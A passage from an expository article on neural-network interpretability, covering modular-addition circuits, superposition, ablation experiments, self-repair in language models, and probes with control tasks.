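| 32 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 1% |

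Each further doubling of the number of phases cuts the largest error to about a quarter. The trained network's phases were not evenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 units, but their standard deviation was almost as large, at 0.049. The measured relative error was 5% for this frequency and between 3% and 5% across all four. With 116 units, evenly spaced phases would give an error below 0.1%, while equally weighted phases drawn at random would typically give about 25%, so the trained arrangement was much better than chance but far from the best possible. Yip and colleagues also proved looser limits on the error directly from the weights.

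A single frequency is still not enough, because its wave is nearly as high at some wrong answers as at the right one. The best wrong answer scores cos(2π/59), or 99.4% of the right answer's score. But different wrong answers score high at different frequencies, so adding the four waves with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 4 and the best wrong answer 1.89.

In this simplified version, the network is always right, but no unit has a correlation above about 0.05 with whether the answer is a particular number, such as 11. The correlations are weak because each unit responds to many different sums, and its activation also depends on the difference between the inputs.

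The explanation does not fit every trained network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency, except in units whose largest component was a constant. Across those 100 networks, 82% of the network and frequency combinations had errors below 0.1. The phases were roughly evenly spaced in only 54 of the 100.

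The phases do not have to be evenly spaced if there are enough units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses ReLU units with separate random phases for the two inputs and an output phase equal to their sum. The probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or both.

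### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of a one-layer transformer on the same addition task. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and answered perfectly, but they combined the numbers differently, so the circular arrangement alone does not determine how a network adds.

The version with ordinary attention used a method that other researchers had already described, the Clock. It multiplies coordinates of the two points to add their angles, and gives each answer a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)). The version with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points and finds which slice of the circle contains it. Its score is

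|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the score gives little information about the sum. This is why the network needs several circles. Pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the circles' errors do not fully overlap, and adding the scores removes many of them. With only one circle left in its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the inputs), the Pizza network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and with three it answered 91.4% correctly.

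Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with strong attention tended to learn the Clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp, and it moved towards stronger attention as the networks became wider. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks they trained had circular embeddings, and some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

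The distinction between Pizza and Clock networks is less clean than the names suggest. When Yip and colleagues compared the scores of their supposed Pizza network with both formulas, the Clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, because most units also had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave's contribution to the score is proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is positive and strongest when a and b are opposite, where the Pizza fails. A description based only on each unit's main frequency would have missed this correction.

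*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. A unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to numbers about 4 away, because 59/15 is 3.93. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. When the inputs are relabelled, units from a Pizza network look the same as simple single-frequency units. Two networks can thus have similar units and equally good outputs but compute those outputs from the units in different ways.

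### Superposition: several features in one unit

In the addition networks, many units share a few frequencies. Other networks have more features worth representing than units to hold them. A feature here means any property of the input, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French". These networks can give each feature a direction across several units instead of its own unit, which researchers call superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference.

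Three features in two units are enough to show it. Point the features f₁, f₂ and f₃ in directions 120° apart, so that

- h₁ = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃
- h₂ = 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃

We read a feature by projecting the two activations onto its direction. If only f₁ is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the features' exact values. If f₁ and f₂ are both active with a value of 1, the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0. If all three features have a value of 1, both activations are 0, so all three readings are 0.

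Suppose the features are independent and equally variable. Then h₁ correlates with f₁ at 0.82, so a researcher might label it the f₁ unit, but it also correlates with f₂ and f₃ at −0.41. The second unit correlates with f₂ at 0.71 and with f₃ at −0.71. A linear readout that uses both units can recover each feature with a correlation of 0.82. No two units could do better for all three features at once, because the shares of the features' variance that a linear readout recovers can add up to at most the number of units. With two units and three features, the average share is at most ⅔, which corresponds to a correlation of √⅔, or about 0.82.

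A ReLU readout can beat that limit when features are rarely active, so superposition works well only for rare features. The reading of f₁ after the ReLU correlates with f₁ at 0.71 if each feature is active half the time, 0.97 if each is active 10% of the time, and 0.997 if each is active 1% of the time.

In larger layers, interference depends mainly on how many features are active together. With random directions across 1,000 units, the overlap between two features is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Ten other active features of strength 1 would change a reading by about 0.1, and 1,000 would change it by about 1, as much as the feature itself. The errors in different readings are also related. In the small example, an active f₂ lowers the readings of both f₁ and f₃ by ½, so a later layer that averaged those two readings would keep the full error.

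### Units as draws from a distribution

Since so many arrangements of units can give the same sum, a description of the whole population may be more useful than a list of its members. Physicists do this for gases, where the distribution of velocities determines the pressure and no single molecule matters. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, write the output of a network with one hidden layer as an average over its N units:

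f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(x; wᵢ)

Here σ is the activation function, wᵢ is the vector of unit i's input weights, and aᵢ is the unit's output weight. If the units behave like independent draws from a distribution of weights, the average approaches its expected value under that distribution as N grows.

In 2026, Dmitry and Lauren's *Mean field sequence* proposed this approach as a way to interpret trained networks. It describes how the units together produce a background, which statistically determines what each unit becomes in training. In a very wide network, one unit has almost no effect on the background, so a correct distribution of units must produce a background that yields the same distribution.

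They tested this on a network with two inputs and a wide hidden layer. Each hidden unit has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point. After training, the points formed a clover leaf. They then trained 2,048 single-neuron models. Each learned independently to predict the difference between the target and the trained network's output. Plotted together, these neurons formed the same clover leaf, and combining them into one network gave a loss very similar to the original network's. When they used the output of a different kind of network, the new neurons no longer matched it.

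The result surprised at least one reader, who asked in the comments how neurons trained on the original network's leftover error could add up to the original network. A penalty on large weights can have this effect. Suppose 2,048 identical units each equal the target y, and their output weights are chosen to minimise half the mean squared error plus 50 times the sum of the squared weights. Trained jointly, the units produce 0.953y, because the penalty keeps the weights slightly too small to reach the target. If each unit is then trained alone on the remaining 0.047y with the same penalty, it gets only a tiny weight. But every unit responds to the same error separately, so the 2,048 weights add up to 0.944, which gives almost the original output. Dmitry and Lauren left the details of their training to a later post, so it is unclear how closely their experiment resembles this case.

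Another reader doubted that the approach could work without a large excess of neurons, since the distribution may have many dimensions and the network has to cover it. The reply was that the prediction for any one input is a single number, and the average of N draws converges quickly however many dimensions there are. For bounded activations, the error given in the reply was about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs. Up to a constant, that is 0.46 for 100 units, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million. But the hard part, according to the same reply, is proving that a suitable distribution exists and is not too complicated.

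The same reader asked about narrow networks that rely on superposition. According to the reply, groups of features in these networks act as separate systems that interfere with each other, so the theory needs heavy modification. Dmitry and Lauren expect the approach to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. Their main example of success is modular addition, where other researchers derived the distribution of units in a very wide network and found that it also held at realistic widths.

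The addition network also suggests that trained units can do better than independent draws. Its phases were spread more evenly than random ones, and its error was several times smaller than random phases would give. However, log(N)/√N measures how far a finite network is from its infinitely wide counterpart, which may itself differ from the target. A systematic error in the distribution of units affects every draw, so adding units only brings the output closer to the same wrong answer.

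## What removing a unit shows, and whether correlation predicts it

When many units share a computation, correlations cannot show which of them the output depends on. Ablation tests this directly: a researcher replaces a unit's activation and sees how the output changes. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a piece of brain tissue and see what the animal can no longer do. In a network, the experiment has four steps:

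1. Choose a unit, a set of inputs and a measure such as accuracy or loss, and run the network as it is.
2. Choose a replacement for the unit's activation. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean over many inputs, and its value on another input (resample ablation).
3. Run the network again on the same inputs with the replacement in place. The weights stay the same, but all later units recompute their activations from the changed value.
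4. Compare the two results.

The difference is the unit's causal effect, but only for that replacement, those inputs and that measure.

### How the replacement changes the result

The small network from the beginning shows how much the replacement value can matter. Reversing the two wrong signs in its readout changes the yes score minus the no score to h₁ + 3h₂ − h₃. With an offset of −3.5, this difference is 5.5 and 3.5 for the two yes inputs and −2.5 and −3.5 for the two no inputs, so the network now gets all four right. The table gives its accuracy when each unit is ablated in turn. In the last column, each yes input swaps the unit's activation with a no input, pairing (4, 1) with (2, 1) and (4, 0) with (1, 3).

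| Ablated unit | Correlation with target | Zero | Mean | Value from the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.95 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| h₂ | 0.71 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| h₃ | −0.90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first unit looks irrelevant, fairly important or indispensable, depending on the value that replaces its output. The second unit gives the same three results despite its lower correlation. The third correlates more strongly with the target than the second does, but none of the replacements changes an answer. Accuracy is also a coarse measure here, because setting the first unit to its mean leaves all four answers right but raises the mean cross-entropy from 0.04 to 0.19.

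Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each input with a partner from the opposite class. If m is the midpoint between the unit's activations on the two inputs, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one, then a replacement v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 puts it midway between the two. In the small network, zeroing the first unit is a dose of −2 for the input (4, 1), which moves the activation well past the partner's value. For (2, 1) the dose is +2, which strengthens the evidence for the right answer. For (1, 3) zeroing changes nothing because the unit is already at zero. An average over the inputs combines these very different interventions.

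No replacement value is best in every network. Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, replacing units' outputs with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero, so they used zero. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit often outputs exactly zero but may almost never output its mean, so the later layers have had more training with zero as an input. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found the opposite in a few fully connected networks, where using the mean did slightly less damage.

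### What correlation leaves out

For a linear readout with least-squares weights, a short calculation gives the damage. The errors of such a readout are uncorrelated with every unit, because otherwise a change in that unit's weight would reduce them. Setting unit i to its mean takes wᵢ(hᵢ − h̄ᵢ) out of the output, so the mean squared error rises by exactly

wᵢ²σᵢ²

A unit's correlation with the target affects the result of removing it only by influencing its fitted weight. In the noise-cancelling pair y + d and d, where y is the target, the second unit has no correlation with y, but removing it raises the error from 0 to 0.25. Removing a unit that correlates with the target at 0.9 but has a weight of zero leaves the error unchanged.

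If the researcher refits the remaining weights after the removal, the damage shrinks to

wᵢ²σᵢ²(1 − Rᵢ²)

where Rᵢ² is the share of unit i's variance that a weighted sum of the other units can reproduce. Take two copies of the target, each with a weight of ½. Removing one costs 0.25 if the readout stays fixed and nothing if it is refitted. The fixed readout shows whether the network currently uses the unit, and the refitted one shows whether it could manage without it.

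The same distinction applies to deeper networks. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), ablation followed by retraining tests whether a model needs a neuron to learn something, while ablation without retraining tests whether it needs the neuron to use what it has learned. The two tests can give very different results. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the filters in either of the two most important layers of an image classifier. After one more pass through the training images, accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original. They repeated this until about 80% of the filters in a layer were gone, and the network still recovered to within 4 points.

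### The dispute over selective units

The formulas cover only the readout. A unit in an earlier layer acts through all the layers after it, so researchers have had to test experimentally whether a strong response to one class predicts damage when the unit is removed.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared each unit's class selectivity with the resulting change in test loss. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how the units rank on the two measures. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted how much a unit mattered. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The researchers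 suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and noted that selectivity for simpler features, such as edges, might give different results.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured each class separately. In their main example, an AlexNet that recognized 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset it.

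In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units cost some class over 10 points. Selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to their worst-affected class. So did units whose activations correlated strongly with the network's predicted probability for a class. (Like choice correlation in neuroscience, this measure relates the unit to the output rather than the target.)

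The largest of 365 losses will be large partly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changed 4% of the answers at random, half for the better and half for the worse. With 200 test images per class, the worst-affected class would lose about 4 points. Chance might therefore explain a loss of a few points, but losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large.

Meyes and colleagues found large differences between units even in overall accuracy. Their digit classifier had only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and was right 94.6% of the time. Removing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 44.5, mostly because the network could no longer recognize the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing a third affected mainly the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. The drop in accuracy was related to how far the removed unit's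 incoming weights had moved from their random starting values during training. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that in their larger network, the total size of a unit's weights predicted the drop in overall accuracy, while its selectivity did not.

### Removing units cumulatively

In single ablation, researchers put each unit back before removing the next. In cumulative ablation, they leave removed units out and measure performance after each removal. They can remove units in random order or rank them by some score. Morcos and colleagues used random orders to compare whole networks, and found that networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks that had learned true labels.

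Zhou and colleagues instead removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on one class. Removing the first five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

Amjad and colleagues retested selectivity in fully connected networks by cumulative ablation. They scored units by mutual information (how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class) and by an information-theoretic version of selectivity. When they ranked units across all layers together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, and removing the least informative units could even do more damage than removing units at random. But when they ranked units within each layer of ReLU networks, removing the most informative or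 most selective ones generally did the most damage.

The two results can both be true because units in later layers tend to be more selective and also more redundant. Suppose three units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers performance by 5, 6 and 7 points. Three units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers performance by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

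This does not fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found no relationship in the later ones. The type of network may explain the rest. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues also found only a weak relationship in networks that used it.

### The sentiment neuron

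The best-known selective unit in a language model is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in 2017 in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network only to predict text, but one unit's activation alone was nearly enough to classify reviews as positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit in 2019. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that this had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment, but in *Selectivity considered harmful* they call the effects equivocal.

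Removing a unit that classifies very well on its own may have little effect if other units carry the same information. Together, the 100 weak units in the earlier example reached a correlation of 0.95. Adding a unit with a correlation of 0.9 and an independent error raises this only to 0.97, even with the best weights, so removing that unit would lower the correlation only slightly. A one-unit classifier shows that the unit carries the information, but the network's output may get most of that information from other units.

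### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation can only show what happens when a unit is missing from a network whose training relied on it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding the selectivity term described earlier to the loss. They did not apply the term to the output layer, which has to be selective to classify anything.

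The main experiments used ResNet18, an image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. With ordinary training, the units' mean selectivity was 0.35 and the network's test accuracy was 51.6%. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the mean to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered mean selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without any penalty. Accuracy dropped below that level only when mean selectivity was under about 0.10. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

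Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%. A penalty of the same strength did not do this kind of harm, which suggests that the harm did not come simply from adding a strong extra term. At a strength of 2, the networks with the penalty were about 6% more accurate than those with the reward.

A network could satisfy the penalty and still be selective if no single unit favoured a class but a weighted sum of units did. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty increased, so selectivity had not simply shifted from single units to combinations of units. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity hardly changed. Class information therefore remained easy to extract close to the output,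 even when individual units showed less of it.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations for the damage from high selectivity. A unit can get a high selectivity score by staying silent on almost every input, but most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs when accuracy had already fallen. Some networks had more dead units, which never respond, but these did not account for the drop in accuracy.

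Leavitt and Morcos note that they tested only convolutional networks for image classification and that their results might depend on peculiarities of the benchmark datasets. The experiments also do not show whether an ordinary network depends on its selective units, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity can learn a different solution.

### Redundant pairs and joint effects

A small effect after removing a unit does not prove that the unit does nothing. Suppose the target is 0 or 1 equally often. In one network, two units both equal the target, and the output is 1 if their sum exceeds ½. In another, two units are 0 or 1 independently of each other, and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is active. The output of the second network is ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is always right. Replacing activations with zero gives these accuracies:

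| Pair | Each unit's correlation with target | Neither removed | Either one removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Exactly one active | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Each unit in the first network correlates perfectly with the target, but removing either one has no effect. Neither unit in the second network correlates with the target at all, but removing either one reduces the network to guessing. The accuracy lost in the single removals adds up to 0 points in the first network and 100 in the second, although removing both units together lowers accuracy by 50 points in each. Amjad and colleagues use pairs like these to show that no score based on one unit at a time can be enough.

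Real networks contain similar groups. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of first-layer units from their digit classifier and found that some pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined. With one such pair removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, though it had recognized all of them when either unit was removed alone. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units before classification failed completely, although 100 of those units were enough to keep full accuracy.

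### Later layers that compensate

Later parts of a network can also mask the effect of removing an earlier part by responding differently when it is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to work without them.

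Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Each head adds its output to a running total, which the readout turns into a logit for every next token (a word or piece of a word). A head's direct effect is its contribution to the right token's logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

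Part of this self-repair comes from a step before the readout, where the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the total, removing it makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else comes out larger. If the right token's logit is 15 and this enlarges the remaining logits by 2%, the logit regains 0.3 of the 0.5 it lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. In one head they studied closely, the enlargement occurred on 91% of the tested tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation, so the choice of replacement also affects how much compensation a researcher sees.

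They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose that one explanation is counterweights that are already active before the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.6, for a net contribution of 0.4. Removing the first neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.4. The later neuron has followed the same rule throughout, even though it appears to have repaired 0.6 of the damage.

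To test this, they had four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They changed the activation of the most important neurons by several doses and measured the contribution of later components at each dose. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise, but a counterweight's should change in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 showed a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). Fifty-two of the 68 opposed the altered neurons and 16 reinforced them. That ratio may not hold generally, because they had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The evidence also covers only one kind of question and doses within the normal range of activations.

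### Strong activations and causal effect

Researchers often name a unit after the few inputs that activate it most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a unit's causal effect those inputs account for. They zeroed each feature map of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the impact on each of 50,000 photographs as the average of the relative changes in accuracy and loss. They then added up the sizes of these impacts, starting with the photographs that activated the feature map most.

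| Share of photographs, most activating first | Share of total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The top 100 photographs each had about eight times the average impact, but there were too few of them to make up much of the total. A unit can also respond to different things at different activation strengths. One feature map responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to animals resembling dogs, so a label based on its strongest activations would miss the animals. The experiment used an image classifier, and the figures may differ for language models.

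A unit's activation also does not show whether the unit raises or lowers the score for an answer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore estimated each feature map's contribution to the output by combining how strongly it responds with how the output depends on it. They then grouped feature maps that tended to contribute together. When they used these groups to choose which feature maps to remove from ResNet-50, they could destroy its recognition of a class with fewer removals than with groups based on activations. Removing 2% of the feature maps in a layer greatly reduced recognition of black widow spiders and left other classes mostly unaffected.

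### Single neurons in language models

Removing one neuron from a large language model usually has too small an effect to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports the results of removing single neurons from a model with 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The median change in the model's loss on its own step-by-step reasoning was 0.000024, but changes below about 0.0001 were indistinguishable from rounding error. Ranking the neurons by importance again on different data did not reproduce the original ranking.

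The same experiments removed 50 groups of 100 neurons each. Removing a whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the effects of removing its neurons one at a time summed to a negative number in every case, which would predict a lower loss. The paper concludes that individual effects cancel instead of adding up. Part of the discrepancy may be measurement error, since the individual effects were below the detection limit. But purely random errors would not give a negative sum in all 50 groups, so either the effects or the measurements must have a consistent bias.

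In other experiments, a few neurons mattered a lot. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. However, they measured this by giving the neurons their values from the opposite kind of statement, which reverses the signal instead of just removing it. If the margin shrinks in proportion to how far the values are moved, setting the neurons to a neutral value would reduce it only about half as much, or by roughly a quarter. That is still a large effect for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

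The two results differ partly because they concern different measures. Average loss over long passages of reasoning can hide the effect of removing an important neuron, just as average accuracy over 365 classes hid the effect of removing the bed unit. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six language models, the damage from removing neurons depended strongly on the kind of task. The researchers removed the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for one task and tested the models on others. Removing neurons chosen for a language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The models could still largely reason, but made grammatical mistakes. When the researchers removed neurons chosen for physical reasoning, the models still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

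Model size may also matter. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* describes removing neurons associated with the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action). This reduced performance on a test of sentence roles by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small and 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which has nearly three times as many parameters. The larger model may have more spare capacity, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

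Cumulative ablation, which removes progressively more neurons, can separate a few important neurons from many unimportant ones. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the highest-ranked neurons in every layer of a language model and measured how strongly its internal activations, rather than the text it wrote, still expressed an emotion. Most of the drop in expression came from zeroing the first two to four neurons per layer, and zeroing up to 128 made little further difference.

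*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a much more drastic result from masking a few carefully chosen neurons together. The models became almost unable to predict text, and their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by a factor of 100,000 to a million. Masking individual neurons did little, which the paper attributes to compensation by the remaining ones. In comparisons on three models with about 70 billion parameters, masking even 1,000 neurons chosen in other ways caused only modest damage.

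The neurons with the largest individual effects may not be the most important set. If two neurons carry the same signal, removing either one alone can seem to have little effect because the other is still present, so a ranking by individual effect can omit both. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method for choosing neurons jointly found sets with larger effects than those made up of the highest-ranked individual neurons.

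## Information that can be read inside a network but does not reach its output

Ablation tests how a chosen unit affects the output. Researchers can also start from a property, such as whether a statement is true, and train a separate predictor, called a probe, to check whether the network's activations contain it. Probes often extract the right answer from a network that outputs the wrong one. This gap is easy to measure, but it is harder to find out where the right answer is lost, or whether the network had computed it at all.

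### Training a probe

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with 5,918 true and false answers. They ran each question with one of its answers through the model and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they fitted a logistic regression to four fifths of the examples:

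p = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here x is the list of the head's activations, θ is the probe's weights, and the sigmoid function turns the weighted sum of the activations into a probability p that the answer is true. Accuracy was measured on the remaining fifth. The model's own weights stayed fixed.

A probe like this is a second readout. In the small network from the beginning, a probe on the first hidden unit could classify all four inputs correctly, while the network's own readout got only two right. The probe's accuracy shows that some set of weights can extract the property, but not that any later part of the network has such weights. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise warns that an unconstrained decoder of brain activity may carry out computations that no downstream brain region does.

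### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training examples can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language model that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word.

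| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on the control task's random tags its selectivity, which is unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit. The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The control can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to tell apart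 in that layer.

Other researchers have criticized the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little itself. The paper therefore questions whether a high score on random tags must come from what the probe learned, since the activations may already contain the information the control task needs.

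More recent controls target the shortcut that researchers suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether copying in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the paper trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

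### Gaps in truthfulness and factual knowledge

In LLaMA-7B, the best probe in Li and colleagues' paper classified 83.3% of answers correctly, but only 31.6% of the model's own answers were true. The paper reports a gap of 40%, although these two figures differ by about 52 points. The figures also come from different tasks, since the probe classifies an existing answer, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the model has to write one.

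The 83.3% is the accuracy of the best of the model's 1,024 heads, and selecting the best inflates it somewhat. Yan and colleagues derived a margin for choosing among many candidates, which is about 7 points here, so the head's true accuracy should be at least 76%. This estimate assumes that the validation examples are independent, but the random split could put answers to the same question in both the training and validation sets.

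To test whether the model could use the information, Li and colleagues shifted the activations of selected heads while it wrote. They compared several directions, each at its best strength:

| Direction of the shift | True answers |
|---|---|
| No shift | 31.6% |
| Random | 32.3% |
| The probe's weights | 36.3% |
| From the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones | 45.1% |

Shifting along the probe's own direction helped much less than shifting along the difference between the means. A likely reason is that the probe's weights are a filter, in the sense explained earlier, whereas the difference between the means is a pattern. Part of the shift along the probe's direction may therefore have gone into directions that only cancel noise.

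Later layers evidently respond to these directions, but the experiment does not show where the information was lost. The original signal may have been too weak, or a familiar misconception may have outweighed it. Some of the gain could have come from evasion, since "I have no comment" counts as true, but the combined score for true and informative answers also rose, from 30.5% to 42.3%.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by having the probe and the output rank the same answers. For each question, they took every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and counted how often each method scored the correct one higher. In one example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, giving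 eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them put three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by its probability of responding "True" when asked whether the answer was correct got five right, and a linear probe got all eight.

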